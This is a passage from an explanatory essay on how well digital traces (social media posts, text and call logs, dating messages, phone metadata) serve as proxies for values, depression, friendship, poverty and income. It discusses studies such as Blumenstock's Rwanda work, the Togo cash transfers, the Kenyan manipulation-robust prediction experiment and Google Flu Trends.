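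Such signs are also easy to change on purpose. Panfilova and Turdakov write that companies such as Amazon and Uber have used models of this kind in hiring. An applicant who learned that a certain app counted in their favour could install it in a minute. Participants in these studies had no reason to do this, because nothing depended on their scores. Even if nobody gamed the scores, a correlation of about 0.3 would mean that about one in five applicants with scores in the top 1% were below average on the trait the employer wanted.

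### Who is in the sample

The other half of Sen and colleagues' framework concerns people missing from the data. Kalimeri and colleagues describe their participants as closely representative of the United States, but only 3.4% were aged 18 to 24, compared with 13% in the census, and 4.5% were Hispanic, compared with 17.8%.

People who share their records may also differ from those who don't. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Keusch and colleagues of more than 900 German Facebook users, in which about 80% were willing to donate their data but only roughly 27% did. Those who trusted researchers more were more likely to complete the donation, and trust could easily be related to the values a study is meant to predict.

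A model trained on one group may fail on another because the same words and sites can mean different things to each. Silva, Lo and Lim (2020), in *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*, studied the Facebook posts of 125 students in Singapore. Many people there write in Singlish, which mixes English with words from Chinese dialects, Malay and other languages, so the researchers had to extend a standard English word list. A program without "chim" ("difficult") in its word list would miss a complaint that used the word.

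The labels also depend on which group is being split. On the combined scale for security, conformity and tradition, these students averaged −0.31, while Chen and colleagues' Reddit users averaged −0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.66. If the scores follow bell curves, a student at the Singapore median would have scored higher than about 80% of the Reddit users, so a median split would label the same person borderline in the Singapore study and clearly "high" in the Reddit one.

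### Averages over groups

Defenders of digital traces can reply that researchers often want to compare towns or countries rather than judge individuals, and that random errors mostly cancel out in those comparisons.

Suppose residents of one region care more about tradition than those of another, by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and that a trace has a correlation of 0.22 with tradition. The average predictions for the two regions should then differ by 0.22 × 0.3 = 0.066 standard deviations. With 10,000 people from each region, the random error in this difference is only about 0.014, so it would be easy to detect. But suppose Snapchat is also more popular in the more traditional region, for reasons unrelated to values, and that this lowers the region's average prediction by 0.1 standard deviations. That region would then appear less traditional than the other, and even a sample of a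 million wouldn't correct the error. When a trace is more weakly correlated with a value, a smaller bias is enough to reverse a comparison.

Borenstein and colleagues tested averages of this kind by using their language model to measure how much people discussed tradition in the Reddit communities of the 50 American states. This measure correlated at 0.55 with a survey of conservative ideology and at 0.63 with a survey of religiosity, both much higher than is usual for individuals.

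This is encouraging, but neither survey measured tradition as Schwartz defines it. The score also measured how relevant posts were to tradition, whether the writer was for or against it. The atheism community had one of the highest tradition scores on Reddit. A state could therefore score high because its residents value tradition or because they often argue about it.

The comparison between countries was a more direct test, because it used Schwartz's own questionnaire results for all ten values. Borenstein and colleagues collected up to 2,000 posts and 2,000 comments for each of 32 countries, translated them into English where necessary and ranked the countries on each value. The average correlation with the questionnaire rankings was −0.03, so there was no overall relationship. They suggest that Reddit users differ from the people who answer surveys, and that people react to one another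 online in a way they don't when filling in a form. The translations may also have added errors. They cite an earlier study by Havaldar and colleagues that used word lists on Twitter posts from different places and also found no correlation with survey data.

Averages should be more trustworthy when researchers compare the same people on the same platform at different times, since many of the biases stay constant. The pupils Sivak and Smirnov studied reported better moods at weekends and on Thursdays, when they left school to take classes they had chosen at a university. Their posts were also more positive on average on those days, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

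## What messaging data can and cannot measure

Most text messages go to one person rather than a public audience, so they might carry more information than public posts about how someone feels and whom they care about. Phones store both the *content* of a message, which is its words, and its *metadata*, which are other facts about it, such as who sent it, to whom and when. Suppose a woman texts her sister nine times between 11 p.m. and midnight on a Sunday. From the metadata alone, this could be a quarrel, a long joke or a plan for their father's birthday. The content would usually settle it, but collecting content is much more intrusive than collecting metadata.

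### Depression and the message log

Depressed people often withdraw from others, so they might text less. *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* (Ren, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies that looked for signs of depression in how people use their devices, excluding location and message content. Calls featured in 31 of the studies and text messages in 21. The most common measure of depression was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27 on how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks.

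Studies disagree on how the number of texts relates to depression. One found that people who texted less were more depressed, another found that depressed participants sent more texts than others did, and four reports, two of them from the same project, found no significant difference. Longer calls went with worse depression in some studies and milder depression in others. Ren and colleagues sorted the measures into 36 features across calls, texts, screen use, apps and typing, and none was linked to depression in a consistent direction across studies.

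Part of the problem is that studies use the same name for different measures. A "call count" may include all calls or only answered ones, over a day or a month. Results can also differ depending on whether a study compares people with one another or follows each person over time. Aledavood and colleagues, whose study is in the review, found no significant difference in the number or length of calls between depressed patients and healthy people. But when they compared each person with their own average, higher depression scores were associated with slightly shorter incoming calls and slightly longer outgoing ones.

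People may also react to low mood in opposite ways. If one person stops replying when depressed and another texts a friend all night, their average number of messages may not change. Another study in the review analysed five people separately and found significant relationships between phone use and mood in four of them, but which measures were related to mood, and in which direction, differed from person to person. Five people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that a model fitted to one person's history could work where a general rule fails.

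Models that combine many features of text logs identify depression better than any single count. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of depressed people they correctly flag and the share of others they correctly clear, ranged from about 0.59 to 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. As with the step counts used to find people in poor health, most of the people flagged could still be false alarms. If 10% of a group are depressed and a model is equally accurate for people with and without depression, 14% of those it flags would be depressed at a balanced accuracy of 0.59 and 32% at 0.81.

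All these figures come from internal validation, which tests a model on people from the same study it was trained on. They joined at the same time, through the same adverts, and often with the same kind of phone. A model can therefore learn a pattern that holds only in that study, and the conflicting results for single features make this a real possibility. Also, 22 of the 74 studies reanalysed existing datasets, so some of the apparent agreement between studies may come from the same participants.

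### What the words add

Most studies of message content work by counting words. A program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) sorts words into categories such as anger, family and first-person singular. In the text "I'm fine, I'll do it myself", three of the six words are first-person singular, and that count is the same whether the sender meant to be helpful or was furious.

Meyerhoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing text message linguistic features*, followed 419 American adults for 16 weeks. An app on each participant's phone counted the words in their messages and sent only the totals to the researchers. Whenever participants contacted someone new, the app asked how close they felt to that person. People with more depressive symptoms used more first-person singular, angry and sexual words when writing to partners, relatives and friends. When writing to colleagues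 and acquaintances, they used more sad and tentative words and said "we" less often. Only one category, words such as "but" and "else" that draw distinctions, was associated with depressive symptoms in both sets of messages.

A model that pools all of a person's messages will mix together the different ways they write to different people. If someone starts a new job and begins texting colleagues, their word counts may change even though their mood has not. Metadata showing who received each message can help separate these patterns.

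In *Prospective associations of text‐message‐based sentiment with symptoms of depression* (2022), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues used the messages of 335 adults to predict their symptoms of depression and anxiety in the following week. With other symptoms held constant, people who used more words about trust, social life and belonging tended to be less depressed but more anxious. The effects were small, with a difference of one standard deviation in word use corresponding to about a tenth of a standard deviation in symptoms.

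Depression and anxiety often occur together, so these two effects can cancel out. In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*, O'Dea, Batterham and colleagues (2025) studied 218 Australian adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. Given the share above the cut-off for each condition, at least half must have been above both.

O'Dea and colleagues gave their participants eight writing tasks, one of which was to paste in a recent message to a close friend every two days. None of the 113 word categories they tested in these messages was reliably associated with depression. The best model for this task explained about 5% of the variation in depression scores, even though it also used age, gender, education and psychiatric history.

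This was a hard test, however. People without symptoms could not take part, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. O'Dea and colleagues also asked for the message with the most text, which is unlikely to be typical, since the median message in Meyerhoff and colleagues' study had about five to seven words. O'Dea's participants supplied 281 words each on average, well below the 500 that other researchers treat as a minimum.

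Another task, in which participants wrote imaginary social media posts, shows the effect of having so little text. The share of sad words correlated with depression at 0.26 across all the posts together, but at 0.18, 0.08, 0.21 and 0.05 in the four separate rounds. When O'Dea and colleagues combined all eight tasks, the predictions of a model that used only words correlated with depression scores at 0.28, similar to the correlations for personality in the previous section.

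The best-known marker of depression is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". Meyerhoff and colleagues found it only in messages to close contacts. O'Dea and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 21 studies that found it in other kinds of speech and writing. *Neural correlates of depression-related smartphone language use in adolescents* reports that teenagers with more symptoms used more first-person pronouns, but that the link with a diagnosis of major depression was not significant. The estimated link with diagnosis was not small, so the study may have had too little data to confirm it.

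Pronouns may be more useful for following one person over time. According to a news item from the Association of American Universities, a University of Oregon team collected more than 22,000 messages from 30 girls aged 11 to 15 over a month and found that the girls used more self-focused language on days when their mood was lower than usual for them. Comparing each girl with herself doesn't control for everything that changes from day to day. For example, a girl who argues with a friend may say "I" more often and also feel worse.

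Predicting who will get better is harder than detecting who is ill now. Vizer, Pierce and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone language features may help identify adverse post-traumatic neuropsychiatric sequelae*, studied 1,744 people who had gone to an emergency department after a trauma such as a car crash. An app recorded the words they typed anywhere on their phones. The researchers looked for patterns in half the data and checked them in the other half. Fourteen language features were associated with the severity of people's symptoms at the time, but only five were associated with later changes in symptoms. For example, people who wrote more about their bodies and health tended to have worsening pain. This seems more likely to reflect people mentioning their pain than a hidden sign of illness.

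### Moving a model from one platform to another

Researchers have far more social media posts than private texts, so they would like to train a model on posts and use it on texts. In *Screening for Depression with Retrospectively Harvested Private versus Public Text*, Tlachac and Rundensteiner (2020) found that models using texts predicted depression better than models using tweets. Few participants supplied both, so the comparison was largely between different people.

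Texts from the last 14 days worked best, which makes sense because the PHQ-9 asks about the same period. Words about air travel, leaders, real estate and exercise were among the strongest signs of not being depressed. These words could equally reflect good mood or money, so a model that relies on them may partly be measuring wealth.

Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *Cross-Platform Difference in Facebook and Text Messages Language Use*, using 120 people who shared both their Facebook updates and their texts. They tested a depression model that other researchers had trained on about 28,000 Facebook users. Its estimates correlated with PHQ-9 scores at 0.38 when it used these people's Facebook updates and 0.29 when it used their texts. Adjusting for words that were more common on one platform than the other raised the correlation for texts to 0.32.

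Liu and colleagues first presented this as evidence that such models lose accuracy across platforms, and O'Dea and colleagues still cite it that way. But with 120 people, a correlation of 0.29 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.12 to 0.45, which includes 0.38. In the published version, Liu and colleagues compared correlations of 0.36 and 0.29, found no significant difference, and concluded that the model carries over between platforms. They changed the title to *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization of Language-Based Predictive Models*.

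The revised conclusion fits the data better, though a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate loss of accuracy. The participants wrote differently in the two places, with more about leisure and achievement on Facebook and more pronouns and everyday verbs in texts. The model may have worked on both because it relied partly on words that relate to mood in a similar way in each.

### Friendship in call records

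Call logs look better suited to measuring friendship than depression, since friends tend to call each other. For *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data* (2009), Eagle, Pentland and Lazer gave 94 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology phones that logged calls and used Bluetooth to detect other participants' phones nearby. The researchers also asked participants who their friends were and how much time they spent near one another.

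People's memories of whom they had been near differed from the phone records, and the errors depended on how recent and memorable the meetings were. For a physical fact like this, the phone records are probably more reliable. Friendship is different, because what two people say about it is closer to the friendship itself. Eagle and colleagues reported that they could identify 95% of friendships from the phone data alone. Coworkers spent time near each other in the office on weekdays, whereas friends also met off campus and at weekends.

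The 95% figure doesn't show how many pairs such a method would wrongly label as friends. A group of 94 people contains 4,371 pairs. If 100 of those pairs were friends, a method that found 95 of them but also flagged 5% of the rest would wrongly label about 214 pairs as friends, more than twice as many as it correctly identified. The setting was also unusually favourable, because all participants belonged to one university and carried phones that could detect one another. Bluetooth would never record someone together with a best friend who lived in another country.

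*You Never Call, You Never Write* (Wiese, Min and colleagues, 2015) compared people's call and text logs with how close they said they felt to each contact. Frequent contact was a fairly good sign of closeness, but little or no contact was a poor sign of distance, because many people whom participants felt close to hardly appeared in their logs. A man may text his plumber often during a renovation but never text his wife because they live together. Others call their parents on an app that the phone company's log doesn't cover.

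Even knowing how two people are related leaves a lot of uncertainty about how close they are. Meyerhoff and colleagues' participants rated closeness from 5 to 35, and the average was 25.9 for partners, relatives and friends and 18.1 for colleagues, acquaintances and similar contacts. Both groups had a standard deviation of about 7. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random contact from the second group would be rated closer than a random one from the first about 22% of the time.

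Ren and colleagues cite research in which the size of people's contact networks and how often they communicated correlated with how much social contact they reported, but note that metadata do not directly capture the quality of a relationship. Logs could therefore help show that someone is seeing fewer people than last year, but a long call log might record either support or arguments.

### Who receives messages on a dating site

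A first message to a stranger on a dating site seems to need little interpretation, since it usually means that the sender is interested. *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets* (Bruch and Newman, 2018) used such messages to rank heterosexual users in four American cities with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages. PageRank gives a message more weight if its sender is also in demand. If Maria and Joan each receive ten messages, but the men who write to Maria receive more messages than the men who write to Joan, Maria ranks higher.

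The rankings were very uneven. One woman in New York received more than 1,500 messages in a month. Bruch and Newman also found that men and women tended to write to people about 25% more desirable than themselves on this scale, and that the chance of a reply fell as the gap grew.

Ranking users by the messages they receive measures demand on one site about as directly as behavioural data can, but it is a less direct measure of whom people find attractive. A user may skip the profile they like best because they expect no reply, so the ranking could understate the appeal of the people at the top. Users also write only to people they see, and the site decides whose profiles to show. Someone the site shows to 5,000 people will probably receive more messages than an equally attractive person it shows to 500.

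A single ranking of desirability can't measure compatibility, because it puts people in the same order for everyone. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) separated desirability from compatibility in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* They asked single people to complete more than 100 measures of their traits and preferences, then sent them on four-minute speed dates. Suppose the average rating of a date is 5 out of 9. Ann rates her dates one point above average, and Ben's dates rate him 1.5 points above average, so we would expect Ann to give Ben 7.5. If she gives him 9, the extra 1.5 points are specific to the pair, which is what people usually mean by compatibility.

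The models predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in how much people tended to desire others, and 7% to 27% of the variation in how much others tended to desire them. They could not predict, from any combination of traits and preferences, how much one person would desire another in particular beyond these general tendencies. The study tested questionnaires, so it doesn't rule out finding compatibility in messages, which contain information about a pair that neither person could have supplied beforehand. The result does cast doubt on any site that claims to calculate compatibility from questionnaires before a couple has met.

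### A match score that changed the messages

OkCupid was one such site. It gave each pair of users a match percentage based on their answers to questions about themselves and what they wanted. Conversations between users offered an obvious check on the score, because if it measured compatibility, good matches should talk for longer. In July 2014 Christian Rudder, one of the site's founders, described an experiment on this in a blog post called *We Experiment On Human Beings!*

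OkCupid had told some pairs with a real score of 30% that they were a 90% match, and had done the reverse to some good matches. Rudder reported how often a first message then led to a conversation:

| Real score | Score that users saw | First messages that led to a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 17% |
| 90% | 30% | 16% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |

In ordinary records, where users always saw the real score, 20% of good matches would have led to conversations, against 10% of bad ones, and the score would appear to work well. The experiment shows that much of this gap came from telling people the score. Actually being a good match added six percentage points among users who saw a score of 30%, but only three among those who saw 90%. The real score therefore accounted for between three and six of the ten points, depending on the comparison, and the displayed score accounted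 for the rest.

The site had partly produced the behaviour that seemed to confirm its measure. Users who see a high score have a reason to write a more careful reply or to forgive a dull opening. The site could not have discovered this from ordinary data, however much it collected, because the displayed score always matched the real one. Any platform that shows people a recommendation and treats their response as evidence of what they like has a similar problem, and it needs to vary what people see to measure the effect.

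Rudder's post was not peer-reviewed, and its data cover conversations on a dating site rather than successful relationships. The displayed score may also have helped some compatible couples who would otherwise have given up after one message. The real score made a difference whichever number users saw, so the experiment does not show that it was worthless.

### Messages that software helped to write

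All the content studies above assume that the sender chose the words. Phones now suggest replies, and a chatbot can write an entire message, so the text may reflect the software's usual phrasing as well as the sender's mood or interest.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised experiments in which people held text conversations with or without automatic reply suggestions. The suggestions made people communicate faster and use more positive emotional language, and partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people gave worse ratings to partners they suspected of using the suggestions. Researchers have used both response time and positive language to look for depression, and in these experiments software changed them directly.

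How much this damages a measure depends on who uses the software. Suppose 2% of a depressed man's words are positive, 4% of a cheerful man's, and 6% of an AI system's. If both men let the system write half of their text, their totals become 4% and 5%, so the gap halves but the order is still right. If only the depressed man uses it, for 60% of his text, his total rises to 4.4% and he looks like the more cheerful man. People who find writing an effort when they are low might well rely on such help most.

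Readers are unlikely to notice when an AI system has written a message. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI system had written self-descriptions, including dating profiles. Participants tended to treat first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. An AI system trying to sound human might therefore use "I" more often, which the kind of model described above could count as a sign of depression.

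Machine-written text can carry some information about a person if the model was trained on that person's messages. In *Improving Mental Health Screening with Predictive and Generative Modeling of Text Messages* (2022), Tlachac trained several kinds of generator on texts from depressed and non-depressed participants and tested whether classifiers could screen for depression using the output. The classifiers did better with some generators than with others, so how much the output reveals about a writer's mood probably depends on the generator.

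None of these experiments measured how much AI assistance reduces a screening model's accuracy on people's everyday messages. To find out, researchers would need to know which words the sender typed. An app that records keyboard input, like the one Vizer and colleagues used, could help. But if someone asks a chatbot to write a message to a date and pastes in the result, the app may record the request but not the message.

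## Field tests of behavioural records in place of surveys

Most studies of messages compared behavioural records with questionnaires when nothing depended on the result. Phone records have been tested more stringently as a measure of poverty. Many poor countries lack recent surveys, and some governments have used phone records to decide who gets money. Economists have tested in the field whether the records identify poor people, whether they reflect improvements in those people's circumstances, and whether they still work once people can earn money by changing them.

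### Finding poor people

A national household survey typically costs more than $1 million and takes 12 to 18 months. Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015), in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, tested a cheaper method in Rwanda. They had records of billions of calls and texts from the country's largest network. They phoned 856 of its subscribers, asked about their possessions and housing, and combined the answers into a wealth index. The phone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks.

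A program then turned each subscriber's log into several thousand measures, such as when they called, how far they travelled and how their contacts were connected. A second step discarded the measures that didn't help predict wealth. Some calling habits are obviously linked to money. In "flashing", for example, a poorer person rings a wealthier friend and hangs up at once as a signal to call back (UW iSchool, 2016).

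For people outside the model's training data, its predictions correlated with the wealth index at 0.68, far above the roughly 0.3 typical for personality. The AUROC was 0.81 for identifying the poorest quarter and 0.72 for the poorest 5%. If scores follow bell curves, a programme that could help a quarter of subscribers would reach about 57% of the poorest quarter, compared with 25% if it chose at random. A programme that could help only 5% of subscribers would reach about 19% of the poorest 5%.

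The predictions were more accurate when averaged. Blumenstock and colleagues predicted the wealth of 1.5 million other subscribers and compared the average for each of Rwanda's 30 districts with a government survey of 12,792 households. The correlation was 0.92. This partly reflects the large wealth gap between towns and countryside, but the predictions also correlated with the survey within urban and rural areas separately. Averaging does not guarantee accuracy, since country averages from Reddit posts had no overall relationship with surveys of values. It worked in Rwanda because the individual predictions were much stronger and people in different regions had taken up phones in similar ways.

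The method has since worked less well elsewhere. In Togo, a similar model's predictions correlated with poverty at 0.46 across the country and 0.31 in rural areas. Togo's government still used the method during the COVID-19 pandemic to send money to the poorest people. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that the government had no traditional poverty data with which to choose them. It paid people registered to vote in the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative areas) and whose phone use suggested they lived on less than $1.25 a day.

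Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) evaluated this choice in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* by counting exclusion errors, the poor people each method would wrongly leave out. The phone model made 4% to 21% fewer of these errors than the geographic methods the government had considered. It made 9% to 35% more than methods that would have required a complete register of households and their circumstances, which Togo didn't have. The phone model was therefore a good choice in an emergency, but it doesn't justify going without a register.

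A better model wouldn't help people who have no phone. In 2019, an estimated 65% of individuals in Togo owned one, although 85% of households had at least one.

### Missing an improvement

A government that uses phone records to find poor people might hope to use the records again a year later to see whether its payments had helped. Blumenstock and colleagues had suggested real-time policy evaluation as a possible use. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, using a randomised trial of the Togo payments.

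The trial covered 49,083 people who had registered and qualified. A random 27,673 of them received five monthly payments of about $15.50 each for women and $13 for men. The rest received the same total later, without knowing in advance that they would. In May 2021, before the second group had received anything, interviewers phoned a sample from both groups and completed 9,511 usable surveys. To limit biased answers, the interviewers weren't told which group a person belonged to and didn't mention the programme until the end of the survey.

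Aiken and colleagues then tried to reproduce these results from phone records. They trained one model on a survey from before the payments and applied it to phone use during the payment period. They trained a second model on the May 2021 survey and used it to predict the outcomes of everyone in the trial. The table shows the estimated effect of the payments in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Survey | Phone model trained before the payments | Phone model trained afterwards |
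|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
| Mental health | 0.072 | no earlier survey data | 0.028 |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| Index of seven outcomes | 0.061 | no earlier survey data | 0.015 |

The survey gains in food security and mental health are small but convincing. The gain in perceived status is less certain, because it loses significance after correction for testing seven outcomes. Almost all the phone estimates are close to zero. The exception is the second phone model's estimate for mental health, which is borderline significant and less than half the size of the survey's. A government that had relied on phone records alone would probably have concluded that its payments did very little.

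A proxy can rank people well and still miss changes in their lives, because differences between people may have different causes from changes within them. Suppose a person's welfare is the sum of a long-term part, such as their education and where they live, and an unrelated short-term part, such as whether they have eaten properly this month. The long-term part accounts for 80% of the variation between people. A phone measure that tracks the long-term part perfectly and the short-term part not at all will have a correlation of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 with welfare. This would look very good in a validation study, but the measure won't change if everyone starts to eat better.

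Several results from Togo fit this explanation. The phone models were best at predicting a poverty score made up of 12 facts about a household, most of which change slowly. The payments had no effect on this score even when it was calculated from interviews, so even a perfect prediction of it would have missed the gains. The score also varied much more from canton to canton than food security or mental health did, so knowing which cell towers a person uses helps a lot in predicting long-term poverty but little in predicting whether that person has enough to eat this month.

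The payments also barely changed how people used their phones, with effects between 0.01 and 0.06 standard deviations across ten easily understood measures. When Aiken and colleagues used a model to predict from phone use who had received the money, its AUROC was about 0.52, barely better than chance. Adding mobile-money records, which contain the payments themselves, raised the AUROC to 0.998, so the method could detect a strong signal when the records contained one.

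Another difficulty was that the people in the trial were so alike. Predictions correlated with the poverty score at 0.38 among subscribers in the 100 poorest cantons, but at 0.25 among those surveyed after the payments. The programme had chosen the people in the later survey because a phone model had scored them as poor, so the correlation was weaker, as it was among the running club's recruits.

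Noise in the survey answers may have mattered more than Aiken and colleagues allow. They argue that the answers can't have been very noisy, because the survey detected the effects of the payments. But averaging over 9,511 people removes most random noise, and none of it is averaged out when a model has to predict each person's answer. Their test with the payments is better evidence, because the records of who was paid had no errors.

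The predictions were no better when Aiken and colleagues used changes in each person's phone use instead of its level, or when they looked only at the two weeks after the first payment. They also cite early results from a separate study of cash payments in Haiti, which suggest that phone-based estimates of food security are too noisy to show an effect.

Researchers have detected larger changes with other traces. Aiken and colleagues describe a study in rural Kenya, where households had received a single payment of $1,000. Estimates of housing quality from satellite images showed effects similar to those from surveys, but noisier. A household may spend $1,000 on a new roof, which is visible in satellite images, whereas $15 a month is more likely to go on food. Anyone planning to judge a policy by a trace should therefore first check whether the policy would change what the trace records.

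### Paying people for how they use their phones

Neither test measured what happens when people change their behaviour to get a better score. People in Kenya have good reason to do so, because many lenders there use models of phone records to decide whom to lend to. About 27% of adults had one of these "digital credit" loans outstanding when Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran the experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. A later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), cites a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and took $30,000 in a day. This is adversarial Goodhart, and lenders usually respond by keeping the formula secret and retraining the model from time to time.

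Björkegren and colleagues wanted a formula that would still work if everyone knew it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, surveyed them about matters such as income, gave them a reasoning test and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. They changed the rules for paying participants from week to week.

In some weeks, participants received a fixed sum regardless of how they used their phones, which showed each person's natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen reward for one kind of behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call. Comparing the two showed how much people changed their behaviour to earn the reward.

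The researchers then use these responses to estimate costs. Suppose doing something d more times than usual costs a person ½cd² in effort and money, so each extra action is harder than the last. If the reward is β per action, the person gains βd − ½cd², which is highest when d = β/c. The researchers know β and observe d, so they can calculate c, which measures the cost of faking. If a reward of one US cent per text leads people to send 29 more texts a week, c is 1/29.

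In an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate the cost parameter c at 0.48 for making a call, 1.11 for receiving one and about 6 for each different person who texts the participant. A reward of one cent would therefore produce about two extra outgoing calls or one extra incoming call, while getting one more person to text would take about six cents per person.

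The last step is to choose how much weight each behaviour gets in the formula. A standard model uses the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour, whereas the robust model uses weights chosen to fit best after people have responded to them. This involves predicting how much each behaviour will change under each possible set of weights, then calculating the error.

A small example shows why this reduces the weight on behaviour that is easily faked. Suppose a charity wants to give each person £1 for every call they would naturally make in a week, plus or minus a fixed amount. The number of natural calls has a standard deviation of 10. Half the people can't fake calls, and the other half will add 15 fake calls for every £1 the charity pays per call.

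If the charity pays £1 per call, the people who can fake calls get £15 more than they should. The charity can lower everyone's payment by £7.50 to keep its budget the same, but it then overpays half the people by £7.50 and underpays the other half by the same amount. If it pays 67p per call, the people who can fake calls add only 10 and gain £6.67. The charity now rewards real differences too weakly, but its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from £7.50 to £4.71, the lowest it can achieve. If it ignores calls altogether, the typical error is £10.

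The problem here arises because the two halves differ. If everyone could add 15 calls, the charity could subtract the same £15 from every payment and nobody would be overpaid, though everyone would have wasted time on the extra calls. In the 2020 version of the Kenyan study, a person at the 90th percentile of faking ability found faking 2.5 times easier than a person at the 10th. With several behaviours to choose from, the robust model can also shift weight from texts to something harder to fake. It may give more weight to an easily faked behaviour if the people it is meant to reward find faking easiest.

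In the final weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted, for example, that they were high earners. It used the standard formula for some participants and the robust one for others. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the exact formula and could move sliders to see how much a given number of calls or texts would earn them.

Showing people the formula made the standard model perform 23% worse and the robust model 9.3% worse. The robust model therefore removed about 59% of the performance loss from disclosure. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 22% to 96%. "Robust" describes the model more fairly than the "proof" in the earlier title, because people who knew its formula still made it less accurate.

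The robust model is almost as accurate as the standard one when the formula stays secret. In the appendix, Björkegren and colleagues used their estimates of faking costs to predict the typical error in payments based on income. With the formula hidden, the predicted error was $3.57 for the standard model and $3.58 for the robust one. With the formula disclosed, it was $3.88 for the standard model and $3.59 for the robust one.

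However, phone use predicted income very weakly in this experiment. In the 2020 version, a simple three-part formula explained only about 1.8% of the variation in income, equivalent to a correlation of 0.13. This reduces the typical error by about 1% compared with paying everyone the same amount, so a formula that becomes a few per cent less accurate when people learn it is worse than equal payments. According to the appendix's predictions, the standard model for income would be worse than equal payments, and the robust model would be about as good. The experiment is good evidence that allowing for faking limits the damage, but it provides little evidence about how well a robust formula would perform where phone records predict as strongly as they did in Rwanda.

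The method also needs weeks of experiments before anyone can use it. Björkegren and colleagues tested a simpler alternative, asking people hypothetical questions about how they would respond to rewards. They predicted that this would give most of the benefit for income, with an error of $3.64 under disclosure. It gave no benefit for scores on the reasoning test. In the full method, the researchers set the effects of faking one behaviour on another to zero because their estimates of those effects were too noisy to use. Real borrowers would also have years, not weeks, to find easier ways to fake their behaviour.

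Retraining can be much worse than planning ahead. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show this, a standard model had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behaviour reduced the error to 1,491, but the next round raised it to 4,215, and the error kept alternating. Each time people faked a behaviour, retraining reduced the weight on it, so they stopped faking it and it looked informative again. The robust model, which anticipates people's responses, had an error of 6.9. These numbers depend on the simulation's settings, and retraining converges in some other cases.

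The researchers describe this as the first field test of a formula designed to withstand faking. The faking made phone use a less accurate measure of income, but it wasn't proxy failure, because sending extra texts didn't make anyone poorer beyond the time and money they spent.

### Drift without gaming

A model can also become less accurate when nobody is trying to influence it. In Togo, the model trained before the payments explained 3.0% of the variation in the poverty score nine months later, compared with 4.9% for a model trained on the new survey. Aiken and colleagues cite earlier work in Togo in which a model's rank correlation with poverty fell from 0.42 to 0.35 over two years. The pandemic may have changed how people used their phones, or how phone use was related to poverty.

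The best-known case is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. It used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or more to appear. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the service's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013, it estimated more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like symptoms that the CDC reported.

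People who searched for flu had nothing to gain from a high estimate. Lazer and colleagues thought a more likely cause of the overestimates was Google's own changes to its search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Someone with a cough might click on a suggested flu search that they would never have typed. The original model was also fragile, because Google had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points. Some terms matched the flu season by coincidence, and the developers had to remove those about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter.

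A simple projection from three-week-old CDC figures was more accurate than Google's estimates. Lazer and colleagues did better than either source alone by combining the search data with the CDC's figures and regularly recalibrating the model. This method works only if the CDC keeps collecting those figures.

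## Institutions that checked a proxy against the real outcome

Researchers could catch the errors in Google's flu estimates because the CDC kept counting doctor visits. Hospitals, schools and employers often act on a proxy for years before anyone checks it against the real outcome. These checks sometimes show that the proxy misled people who were all acting honestly.

### Extra heartbeats and deaths

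A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, which can cause extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats worried doctors because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Drugs that suppressed extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. The beats were also easier to measure than deaths, since a portable monitor can count them in a day, while comparing deaths requires following many patients for months or years.

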